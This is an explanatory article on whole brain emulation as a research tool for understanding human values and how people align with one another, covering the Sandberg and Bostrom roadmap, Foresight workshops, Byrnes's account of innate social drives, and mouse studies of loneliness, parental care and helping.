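# Whole brain emulation as a way to study human values and how people align with one another

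## What is whole brain emulation, and what could researchers do with an emulated brain?

Whole brain emulation means copying how a particular brain works into software that then behaves as that brain would. Researchers would scan the brain in very fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model of its cells and connections, and run the model. People often call the idea "uploading", and it has long appeared in science fiction. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007, set out the technologies it would require, and researchers in the field still use its vocabulary.

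Nobody has emulated a human brain. In May 2026, Ed Muir reported in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that scientists think it is probably a few decades away. Some AI safety researchers are still interested in the idea. An emulated person would be a running software copy of a human brain, with whatever body and surroundings its makers give it. It would be a human mind that experimenters could record, copy and alter. They might use one to learn what people value and why people only sometimes look after one another.

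### Emulation, simulation and imitation

The word comes from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict definition. Describe a system by its state x, a rule f that updates the state from moment to moment given the input I, and a rule g that turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

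A second system, with update rule F, simulates the first if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that its internal workings match as well as its outputs.

The strict version does not work for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that two runs with slightly different starting points drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy will do something the original might have done, but not exactly what it would have done.

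A language model that imitates people is not a brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) considers a model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This difference is serious for anyone studying values, because an imitation can give the same answer as a person without containing any of that person's reasons for it.

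The distinction between emulation and simulation is less clear in practice, because researchers now use "emulation" for two different projects. High-fidelity emulation builds a model from a detailed scan of the brain's cells and connections. Low-fidelity emulation learns a model of a brain or person from recordings of neural activity and behaviour, without copying the underlying cells. By the strict definition, a low-fidelity emulation is closer to a simulation, since its internal rules are only fitted to the recordings. Partial emulations cover part of a nervous system, such as the retina.

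### The steps of the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a dead brain, technicians would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into pieces and image every piece. Sandberg and Bostrom thought scanning a living brain without destroying it would be much harder. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and participants in the 2007 workshop settled on a required resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The main product of the scan is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them.

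Translation turns this static map into a model of how the cells behave over time. Software first corrects distortions in the images, traces each cell through them and finds the synapses. It then has to identify cell types and estimate quantities that the images don't directly show, such as how strongly one neuron drives another. How to infer function from structure was an open question in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call it unsolved. They also add a step before the scan, in which researchers record the living brain's activity. These recordings help researchers estimate quantities that the wiring alone doesn't determine, and researchers can check the finished model against them.

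Running the model takes a body and a world as well as memory and processing power. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate environment, which gives the brain enough input for experimenters to evaluate it, from a convincing one, which the emulated person could hardly tell from reality. They thought existing game engines might be adequate, and that a convincing world would matter mainly for the emulated person's long-term well-being. Research on values probably requires more than an adequate environment, because a study of how people treat each other has to include other people who are believable enough for the emulated person to treat them as people.

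One of the two assumptions that whole brain emulation depends on is scale separation. This means that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, finer detail stops mattering to behaviour, so a model at that level can leave it out. If no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, participants placed the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

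The other assumption is that one can copy a brain without understanding it. A builder needs to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that someone might know all of this and still not understand how the parts produce intelligence. The same must be true of kindness or loyalty. A finished emulation would contain the causes of a person's values, as the original brain does, but researchers would still have to find them by experiment.

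How good the copy has to be depends on what one wants from it. Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success, above the mere possession of a scan and a database of parts:

| Level of success | What the emulation must do |
|---|---|
| Functional | Produce a good range of the brain activity typical of the species, such as sleep or waking states |
| Species-generic | Show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
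| Individual | Resemble the original brain more than any other brain, and keep most of its memories and skills |
| Social role | Fill a particular place in society, such as a job; at the limit, pass for the original among people who knew them |
| Mind | Have conscious experience of the same kind as the original |
| Personal identity | Count as a continuation of the original person |

A question about people in general, such as why humans help strangers at all, might need only a species-generic emulation. To find out what one woman values, researchers would need an individual emulation. None of the levels on the list mentions values, however. A copy could keep the woman's memories and skills but care a little less about her children, and a test of memory and skill would miss the change. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025)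 uses tests of function to decide how much fidelity is enough. Under that approach, researchers who want to study caring must first devise a test for it.

### What this has to do with AI

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to the values or intentions of the people it should serve. The problem is most pressing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, because such a system could do great damage by pursuing the wrong goal. The parallel concept for people, human-human alignment, is the degree to which one person reliably acts in another's interests, or according to another's wishes, even when free to do otherwise. For example, a nurse who takes just as much care when a patient will never find out is highly aligned with that patient.

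*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence and that they can cooperate. Something in the brain, together with the societies people grow up in, makes them care about one another. If researchers knew what it was, they might be able to build a version of it into a machine.

Humans are also a worrying model. Mineault and colleagues concede that people wage war, favour their own family, party or race, and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries. They doubt that copying even an exemplary mind, such as Gandhi's, would solve the problem, and they recommend selecting only particular good properties of the brain. Following that advice requires knowing which mechanisms produce the good properties and whether they also produce the bad ones. Devotion to one's own children and indifference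 to other people's might, for example, come from the same mechanism. If emulation can contribute to alignment research, it is by answering questions of this kind.

### Instrument, worker, standard

Advocates of emulation often fail to distinguish between three uses for it. The first is as a research instrument, with experimenters studying an emulated brain to find out how human values arise and when they fail. The second is as a trusted worker, with emulated people doing alignment research or other sensitive jobs in place of an AI system that nobody can vouch for. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) refers to this second use when it describes software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The third is as a standard for AI, with the system's goal defined as whatever the emulated person would approve of on reflection.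 *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates some of these uses. It assesses whether emulations could reduce risk while AGI and superintelligence arrive, and leaves aside their possible role as a "ground-truth" for human values.

Who is suitable to copy depends on how the emulation will be used. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the high-impact careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a warning that emulations might inherit human motives, and that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". Such motives would be a grave defect in an emulation used as a worker, and a worse one in an emulation used as a standard, but they are hardly an objection to using one as a research instrument. A researcher who wants to know why people betray each other can learn a good deal from a copy of someone inclined to betrayal, provided that the copy is accurate and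 is given no authority.

Studying an emulated brain has its own weakness, because the findings help only once someone turns them into a method for training AI systems, which may be built very differently from a brain. An emulated worker, by contrast, could in principle help on the day it starts running.

### Experiments that software would allow

Sandberg and Bostrom called an emulation an "ideal test bed" for neuroscience. The case for using one in research rests on a few operations that are easy with software but difficult or impossible with brain tissue. Each operation has some counterpart in a living brain, and each requires the emulation to be accurate in a different way.

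The simplest thing researchers could do with an emulated brain is record all of its activity. Every variable in a running program can be inspected, so an experimenter could log the state of every neuron in the model while an emulated person decides whether to keep a promise. Nothing close to this is possible in a living human brain. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but according to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a write-up on the forum LessWrong, its resolution is only about a millimetre in space and a second in time. Electrodes can record single cells, but they destroy others. One commenter under the write-up estimated that a Utah array, a common implant, destroys roughly 200 neurons for every one it records, and that the newer Neuropixels probe destroys about 2.5. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured every spike in more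 than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm.

However, the log from an emulation would be complete only for what the modellers had included. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most present models leave out neuromodulation, the process by which certain chemicals change how whole groups of neurons respond. If attachment to a friend depends partly on such chemicals, the log from a model without them would lack part of the explanation. A log can fully explain a behaviour only if the model includes the causes of that behaviour, and researchers do not yet know which biological details those are.

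Saving a state and running it again may be the most valuable operation for studying human-human alignment. Suppose an emulated woman is about to answer a request for help. The experimenter saves her state, lets her answer, restores the saved state, changes one word of the request and lets her answer again. This wouldn't work with a living person, because she would remember the first request. Psychologists instead give the two versions to two groups of people and compare the average responses, which shows how the wording affects people overall but not how it affects a particular person.

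Rerunning an emulation with the same random numbers gives the same answer every time because of how computers work, so the repetition reveals nothing about the person's character. To measure how reliably the emulated person helps others, researchers would supply fresh noise on each run and count how often the person helps, whether in nineteen runs out of twenty or in eleven. Nobody can observe this frequency for a single decision in a single life. The count is meaningful only if the emulation's noise has the same size and structure as the brain's. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires a copy to stay within the range of things the original might have done. For this experiment, the copy would also have to do each of those things about as often as the original would.

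Copying extends the same idea to longer periods. Identical twins are the closest natural case, and Mineault and colleagues cite twin studies as a reminder that people with the same genes can lead very different lives. But twins never shared their memories, and researchers may not decide how they live. Copies of an emulated person would be identical up to the moment of copying. An experimenter could then give one copy a year of authority over others and another a year of dependence, and see whether they still care about the same things. The emulation would have to learn as a brain does, with synapses that change at the right rate and in response to the right signals. A copy with fixed synapses might be adequate for a short conversation but would be useless for a year-long experiment.

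A thousand copies of one volunteer are still a sample of one in a study of humanity, but copying also tempts researchers to count them as more. The organisers of the January 2023 workshop named sampling bias among the risks of emulation, and the first people to volunteer for destructive brain scanning are unlikely to be typical.

Researchers could directly test what causes a behavior by editing a single circuit in the emulation. They could weaken one pathway, watch whether the emulated person still comforts a crying child, and then undo the change. Neuroscientists already do something similar in animals with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. In people, they depend mostly on strokes, surgery and electrical stimulation, which are cruder and rarely reversible at will. Even small edits can matter. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which stimulating individual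 neurons influenced a decision about a sensation.

This operation places the greatest demands on the model. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings of a brain are often compatible with many different settings of the model's parameters. Two models that behave alike when undisturbed can differ once someone interferes with them. An emulation could therefore behave like the original in every conversation and still give wrong results when researchers interfere with its circuits. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of emulations to include responses to controlled interference. The problem is worse for low-fidelity emulation, because a model that has learned only from recordings may have no part that corresponds to the circuit in question. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, summarises a talk in which Patrick Mineault recommended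 virtual brains of this learned kind because researchers can observe them fully, repeat experiments on them and remove parts at will. Researchers can do all of this with the software, but they would have to check against real tissue each time to learn whether removing a part of the model shows what would happen in the brain.

Researchers could also change the speed at which an emulated brain runs, which has almost no equivalent in studies of living people. Someone who wants to know how a person's values shift over forty years has to follow that person for forty years. With enough computing power, an emulation could go through those years sooner, or it could run slowly enough for observers to intervene between one thought and the next. Changing the speed doesn't distort the results as long as the body and surroundings keep pace. If an emulated man ran at ten times normal speed and talked to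 ordinary people, every reply would seem to take ten times as long, and his impatience would be a product of the set-up. Small errors can also build up over long, fast runs, so passing a ten-minute test is little evidence that a model will still be accurate in its fortieth year.

If an emulated person can suffer, rerunning a painful hour makes them suffer through it again, so the ease of these operations is a reason to use them cautiously.

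### The workshops of 2023 and 2024

Organised discussion of emulation as an alignment project is fairly recent. In November 2022, participants at a Paris meeting of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies, concluded that neurotechnology for alignment deserved a closer look. Sixteen researchers and specialists followed this up in a two-hour meeting in January 2023, with a keynote from David Dalrymple. They sorted their ideas into six clusters. Two involved using brain-computer interfaces, devices that link a brain directly to a machine, to extract human knowledge or to supply a reward signal, a running score from which an AI system learns what to pursue. Two more aimed to strengthen people, through neurotechnology in general or through "cyborgism", the close interleaving of human and machine thought. The last two were whole brain emulation and understanding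 how humans form values.

The last two appeared separately. Under emulation, the participants imagined emulated people as workers, either competing with AGI or solving the alignment problem as a team. Under value formation, they proposed investigating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain contains innate structures that help moral reasoning develop, and building such structures into AGI if he is right. In the recorded examples, nobody proposed using an emulation to investigate this claim.

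The participants then ranked the clusters by development time, cost, feasibility and impact on alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that the approaches with the highest expected impact also looked the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was the exception, because it ranked low on feasibility without ranking high on impact. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Small groups of volunteers ranked six items in part of a two-hour meeting, and nobody chose to join the group on cost, so the organisers quickly filled in those ranks. Participants were also told to judge impact as if an approach were guaranteed to succeed and to ignore how soon AGI might arrive, so a high impact rank is weak evidence that an approach is worth pursuing.

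The organisers shared their write-up before a larger meeting, which Foresight Institute held near Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023. Sandberg and Foresight's Allison Duettmann chaired it, and about thirty researchers attended. Many people had come to expect AGI sooner, and the organisers wanted to know whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward in time to reduce the danger from AGI. They thought this strategy made sense only if AGI was not extremely close, effort could speed up emulation a good deal, and the haste would not create other risks. The participants voted small grants to the projects they found most promising. First place and 3,000 dollars went to a survey of methods for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins. Second place and 2,000 dollars went to a plan to find the simplest set of neurons that one could upload while verifying that a memory had survived.

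A year later, on 21 and 22 May 2024, more than sixty people met in Berkeley. Rao describes four pathways that Foresight set out: high-fidelity emulation, low-fidelity emulation, brain-computer interfaces, and "prosocial" approaches, which try to give AI systems particular human traits and values. The study of human concern for others was thus again listed separately from emulation. One speaker, however, linked the two more closely. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, an organisation that develops brain-mapping methods, argued that connectomes could help alignment in several ways, and he listed first the study of the neural circuits that encode social instincts.

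## Where in the brain do human values come from, and could a map of it show them?

Andrew Payne hopes that connectomes could reveal the circuits behind social instincts, but this requires that such circuits exist. Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience at the Astera Institute to inform AGI safety, has argued for years that they do. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he traces all human desires, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to innate drives centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, two fairly small structures deep in the brain. If he is right, researchers could learn a good deal about why people care for one another by studying a small part of the brain, long before anyone emulates a whole brain.

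### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is no use to the animal at first but improves through experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits follow rules set by the genes. His *Book review* of a work on the hypothalamus gives an example of such a rule: if the animal is about to starve, lower its sex drive, raise its tolerance of pain and make eating more rewarding.

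The two systems interact through reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and comes to prefer those that score well according to a rule called the reward function. In Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem computes this function from the state of the body and crude sensory signals, and the Learning Subsystem learns how to get whatever scores well. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may run much the same learning algorithm, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high social status. Byrnes admits that this example is too simple. A person comes to want to get out of debt, for instance, only after years in which the Learning Subsystem has connected money and other people's opinions with things that the innate drives reward or punish.

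On this view, intelligence doesn't by itself produce kindness. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. He infers that someone could build a brain-like AGI without social drives, and probably would, because nobody knows how to write those drives down. His evidence comes partly from knowing a few such people. It supports the claim that general intelligence doesn't require the usual social drives, but it doesn't show that a mind could become intelligent with none, since Byrnes thinks sociopaths have some.

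He therefore wants a research field of reward function design, to study what reward function could make a learning system care about people. He complains that neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms mostly study how reward changes the cortex and striatum, and seldom study how the brain calculates the reward. If they work out the learning algorithm first, engineers may be able to build an AGI without knowing how to make it compassionate. People also disagree about whether brain mapping would itself make that happen sooner.

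Anatomy offers the two-part division some support. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort neurons by the genes that are active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, points out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, while the brainstem, hypothalamus and some neighbouring regions have the most types. Its explanation is that learning regions grow by adding copies of the same few types, while steering regions grow by adding new types for new tasks. However, the preprint starts from the same division as Byrnes, so it shows that the atlases fit his account but did not arrive at it independently. Breathing and swallowing also need specialised cells, so the pattern could arise even if people learned all of their compassion.

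The preprint also cites case reports in which doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus of patients, who then felt despair or shame or became extremely generous. These cases bear more directly on social motives, although a current applied at one point also affects the areas connected to it.

### How genes could make one person care about another

A drive to care about people is harder to build than hunger. Genes can connect a blood sugar sensor to the feeling of hunger, but the cortex builds a thought like "my friend is sad" from experience, so no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem and tries to solve it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

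He begins with simple detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices, touch and other signs of a conspecific, meaning a member of the same species. These detectors switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Learning circuits, mostly in and around the striatum and amygdala, then learn which thoughts tend to occur with the flag. After enough experience, the thought of an absent friend can switch it on.

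For this to work, the brain has to attach its lessons to the right thoughts. Byrnes's example is someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. The brainstem forces attention onto the spider, so the person learns to be nervous about spiders and not about Taylor Swift. He proposes that the brain also shifts attention in response to other people. When the conspecific flag comes on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. If the cortex represents a feeling during that gap, the feeling probably belongs to its model of the other person, and the Steering Subsystem can react to it as the other person's feeling.

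Byrnes proposes that these parts form a "compassion / spite circuit", which makes it rewarding to see people one likes feel pleasure and people one hates suffer. The circuit would also make people want others to like them, because it is most active at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about them. If compassion and spite do share a circuit, a designer who copied compassion into a machine could not assume that spite would be left out. The designer would have to know what determines whether the circuit treats someone as a friend or an enemy.

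Byrnes calls the detectors and the learned associations "rock-solid in my mind". He is fairly confident about the trick with attention and much less confident about the compassion / spite circuit, which he describes as speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has located the conspecific flag, but he guesses it is among the small cell groups of the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where many social functions seem to be.

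### What a map would add, and what it would miss

Byrnes estimates that the Steering Subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten of them a year. Both figures are rough, but at that pace the work would take centuries. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that cheap and plentiful wiring maps would speed it up. He already relies on small-scale tracing studies, which follow the connections of one cell group at a time, and would trade twenty functional MRI papers for one such study.

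He expects a map of the cortex to be much less informative than one of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex's wiring mostly records what one individual has learned, much as the parameters of a trained AI model do, and gives only indirect evidence about the learning algorithm. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the wiring is a large part of the innate rule that researchers want to find. Existing maps are poorly suited to finding that rule. Marblestone and Payne note in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that electron microscopy has produced maps of cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex, which omit the deep structures most relevant to reward and sociality.

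To look for the conspecific flag, a researcher could start with brainstem cells that respond to faces. The map would show every group of cells they send signals to, and Byrnes would study each group in turn as a candidate. The flag should also receive signals about voices and touch, so the researcher would trace each candidate's other inputs and then propose a rule that its cells compute. Next, the researcher would record the cells in animals, switch them on and off, and see whether the rule predicts what the animals do. Finally, researchers could use a running model of the brain to test the rule in many more situations than an animal experiment allows.

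The map alone would not supply the rule. A connectome leaves out glial cells, which support and influence neurons, and any information that cells store by changing which genes are active. It also omits chemicals that spread outside synapses, and the neuropeptides (small signalling molecules) and receptors through which many hypothalamic cells communicate. It can therefore miss one cell group's influence on another when no synapse connects them. Because the map is static, it also doesn't show when cells are active. Byrnes accepts these limits and would like maps that at least include neuropeptides and their receptors.

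He would also prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Columbia University's *Researchers at Columbia's Naomi Berrie Diabetes Center Illuminate the Complexity* describes a comparison of the human and mouse hypothalamus in which most cell types matched but the networks that regulate their genes differed. A mouse study can suggest where to look in a human brain, but the human cells may work differently.

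### A circuit for loneliness

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has studied one social drive in unusual detail, showing how much a wiring map could contribute. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) took adult female mice that had lived with their sisters, housed them alone for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent together afterwards. An hour of company satisfied the need that had built up over five days, much as a meal ends hunger. The effect appeared in all six strains tested, but it was strong in the FVB strain and weak in two others.

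The team then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the region where Byrnes would look for his flag. One group, the isolation neurons, became active when a mouse was alone and fell quiet when company arrived. A separate group, the reunion neurons, did the opposite. Of the two, only the isolation neurons' activity tracked how strongly a mouse sought company afterwards.

The team used optogenetics to test cause and effect. When they switched on the isolation neurons in ten mice that already had company, the mice sought more of it. In another test, eight mice avoided a chamber where the team switched on the same cells, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Silencing these cells before a reunion reduced the mice's interest in their sisters. Switching on the reunion neurons also reduced that interest, and mice liked the chamber where this happened. But silencing the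 reunion neurons during a reunion did not make the mice seek more contact. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the cells, or that something else also satisfies a mouse's need for company.

Tracing the wiring showed that the reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons. About 80 per cent of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, so they can probably switch the isolation neurons off. The isolation neurons have several separate outputs. Stimulating the branch to a region called the lateral habenula made mice avoid a place without changing how they ate or behaved towards others. Stimulating the branch to another part of the hypothalamus suppressed eating, but did not make the mice avoid a place or change how they behaved towards others.

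The mice sensed through touch that they had company. After three days, mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider were as eager for contact as mice kept entirely alone. Isolated mice sought less company after running thirty times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but not after running through a bare one. In recordings from a similar cloth tunnel, soft touch quietened more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

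The need for company follows the kind of crude sensory rule that Byrnes expects in the Steering Subsystem, because a piece of cloth can partly satisfy it. But the reunion neurons are probably not his general conspecific flag, which should respond to any member of the species. They responded much less to an unfamiliar female or a pup than to a reunion with a sister.

A connectome would have shown the team that the two groups of cells are connected and which brain areas send them input. It would not have shown which cells are active when an animal is isolated, or that their activity is unpleasant. The team learned those things by recording and stimulating cells in living animals. This supports Byrnes's more modest claim that researchers could use maps to decide which experiments to do first.

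### From wanting company to looking after others

A lonely mouse that seeks contact serves its own need, so a loneliness circuit explains little about how people align with one another. Parental care is closer to such alignment. According to *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, damage to the medial preoptic area stops female rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, without grossly impairing movement or perception. Researchers have found similar effects in mice, marmosets and sheep.

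*Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025) examines what activates these parenting neurons. In eight mothers and eight virgin females, the researchers gave a nearby group of hypothalamic cells an artificial receptor that let a drug activate them. Half the mothers and half the virgins received the drug, and the rest received salt water, with no pups present. In the mothers, the share of parenting neurons that showed a marker of recent activity was 7.7 per cent after salt water and 48.1 per cent after the drug. The share also rose significantly in the virgins, and activating the same cells made virgins behave more like parents.

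In male mice, care for pups can depend on more than which brain cells connect to which. Males may attack pups before their first litter, and they usually become gentler as the birth approaches. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (2026) describes a pathway into the medial preoptic area that makes fathers more likely to kill pups when researchers stimulate it. Cells that release the hormone oxytocin quieten that pathway. A map of the connections alone would not show how much oxytocin was acting on them, so it might not show whether a male was dangerous to pups.

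Mice will also groom a cagemate that is in pain and lick its injury. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, found that this happens when the observer comes to share the other's stress. Hypothalamic cells release the hormone vasopressin onto neurons in the amygdala. These neurons then act on the brain's reward system, which makes the grooming rewarding. This looks rather like Byrnes's compassion, since one animal's distress changes another's feelings in a way that leads it to help.

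The behaviour may still have a selfish explanation. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, mention that rodents may "help" in order to stop an alarming signal or prepare for a threat. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* (2025) raises a similar doubt about reports that mice try to revive unconscious companions. Oxytocin can prompt a mouse to approach and investigate, which alone might explain why it touches its companion's mouth and eyes. Stimulating a circuit can show that it causes grooming, but researchers need other tests to learn whether the animal is acting for the other's sake. An emulated person could at least report their reasons, which researchers could compare with the circuit's activity.

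### How much do people learn to value?

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, accepts much of Byrnes's picture, including a cortex that learns from scratch and simple innate rewards. It places values in what the brain has learned. When a child drinks juice and enjoys its sweetness, the reward strengthens a tendency to seek juice, which becomes active when juice seems available. Pope and Turner call such tendencies shards. On their account, the reward function helps form a person's values but is not itself what the person values. Two people with identical innate drives could care about very different things if their childhoods differed.

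Byrnes could agree with most of this, since he also distinguishes drives from goals, but in practice the two views differ on where to look for values. If shard theory is right, a perfect map of the Steering Subsystem would omit most of what a person cares about, and researchers would need either the learned contents of the cortex or a record of how the person acquired them. A scan of an adult brain would contain the learned values, but to see them form, researchers would have to emulate a young brain and let it mature.

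Experience changes how mice treat one another. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* (2026), one of a pair of mice spent thirty minutes under restraint and then returned to its companion. Companions that had grown up in a group groomed the stressed mouse more than they groomed one that had merely been away, and familiarity made no difference. Mice isolated in adolescence had lasting difficulty helping. Isolation might have damaged the development of an innate circuit, so this does not prove that mice learn to help. Reciprocity is better evidence for learning. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) cites earlier work in which animals that had received help became more willing to give it, sometimes to animals other than their original helper.

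Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay divide human values into three parts: drives that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and the products of social and cultural history. Mapping the hypothalamus could help mainly with the first. A vegetarian's refusal to eat meat may depend on a capacity for sympathy that other mammals share, but also on arguments she has read and the tradition she grew up in. Emulating her whole brain would capture the culture she had absorbed, but it would not explain why her society had produced those arguments.

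Researchers also disagree about whether basic emotions have circuits of their own. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, described seven basic emotional systems in mammals, including FEAR, CARE and PLAY. Part of his evidence was that electrically stimulating the periaqueductal grey, in the brainstem, makes animals freeze or flee, and that they later avoid the place where it happened. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs emotions from more general ingredients and has no dedicated circuit for each. Byrnes finds Panksepp's evidence somewhat misleading. He describes the periaqueductal grey as a "switchboard" of many small cell groups with different effects, and he doesn't expect innate circuits to match the English words for feelings one to one.

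Even his small cell groups may be too simple a picture. Neuroscientists recorded from twenty hypothalamic regions at once in freely moving animals and found that the neurons representing social and fearful behaviour were spread across regions, and that many responded to more than one thing. Some ensembles were still concentrated in particular places, so location remains informative. But a researcher who looks for compassion in a single cluster on a map could easily miss much of the circuit.

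Sarma, Hay and Adam Safron have warned against basing AI design on findings about human values that nobody has reproduced, and propose a systematic effort to replicate the most important ones first. The animal studies above give some reason for this caution. Many of the tests by Liu and colleagues used between five and twelve mice, and one measurement of dopamine used three. Their isolated FVB mice preferred the cloth tunnel, but C57 mice, a common laboratory strain, did not. The main effects of the isolation neurons appeared in both strains, so they support a general claim better than the preference for cloth does. A mistake about mouse behaviour would do far more harm if engineers built it into the reward function of a powerful AI system.

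### Values that depend on a body

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that looking only at the brain is too narrow. The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities within limits, and Miller treats these as values in their own right, though the brain is unaware of most of them. He remarks that enthusiasts look forward to whole brain emulation but not whole body emulation, as if the body were disposable. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight, so he suggests that an AI system aligned only with brains might leave most of the human being unrepresented.

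That percentage proves little, since an organ's weight doesn't give it a moral claim. A set point for blood acidity is also arguably not a value in the same sense as loyalty. But Miller's objection has a stronger form that doesn't depend on the body having values of its own. Many of the brain's drives respond to signals from the body, and an emulation that receives the wrong signals may want the wrong things. Even a perfectly copied reward function could give different results if its inputs changed.

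A simulated body would therefore have to supply hunger, fullness, pain, heartbeat, breathing, and hormones that rise and fall as they do in a real body, as well as sight, hearing and movement. The brain would also have to influence these, since fear speeds up a person's heart and the person then feels it. Even swallowing depends on signals about breathing and the contents of the stomach. Touch may matter as much as any of these for research on how people treat one another.

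When Liu and colleagues used a drug to dull mice's sense of touch just before a reunion, the mice went on seeking contact for longer than usual. When the team genetically removed certain touch-sensing neurons, the mice sought less contact after isolation. Similarly, an emulated man who suddenly lost his sense of touch might seem needy, and one who had never had it might seem indifferent to company. In both cases, researchers could mistake a fault in the simulated body for part of his character.

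Not every missing signal would have such effects. Byrnes points out that people adapt to the removal of glands and to paralysis from the neck down, so a simplified body might be good enough for some studies. To find out which simplifications are safe, researchers could remove signals from an emulation one at a time and see whether its treatment of other people changed. They would first need a simulated body complete enough for comparison.

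## Does a perfect copy of a person settle what that person values?

Suppose researchers overcame all these difficulties and built an emulation that did what the original person would have done in every situation. They could then predict that person's actions perfectly, but they might still not know what the person values. People often act against their own goals, and a perfect prediction doesn't show which actions are mistakes.

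Suppose a man resolves on Sunday evening to give up smoking and lights a cigarette on Monday afternoon. His emulation would do the same, but a friend who wants to help him also needs to know whether he wants to stop. If he does and gave in to a craving, the friend should hide the cigarettes. If he enjoys smoking and made the resolution to end an argument with his sister, the friend should probably leave them where they are.

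Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an idealised version of this puzzle the "easy goal inference problem". Someone has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved. A flawless emulation would amount to such a table. More accuracy wouldn't help, because even a perfect model of behaviour only lets an AI system imitate the person, and a system that imitated the smoker would smoke. To do better for him than he does for himself, the system needs a model of his mistakes.

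### How researchers infer goals from behaviour

Economists and computer scientists already infer people's goals from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods of both fields. The computer scientists' method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain people's actions. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

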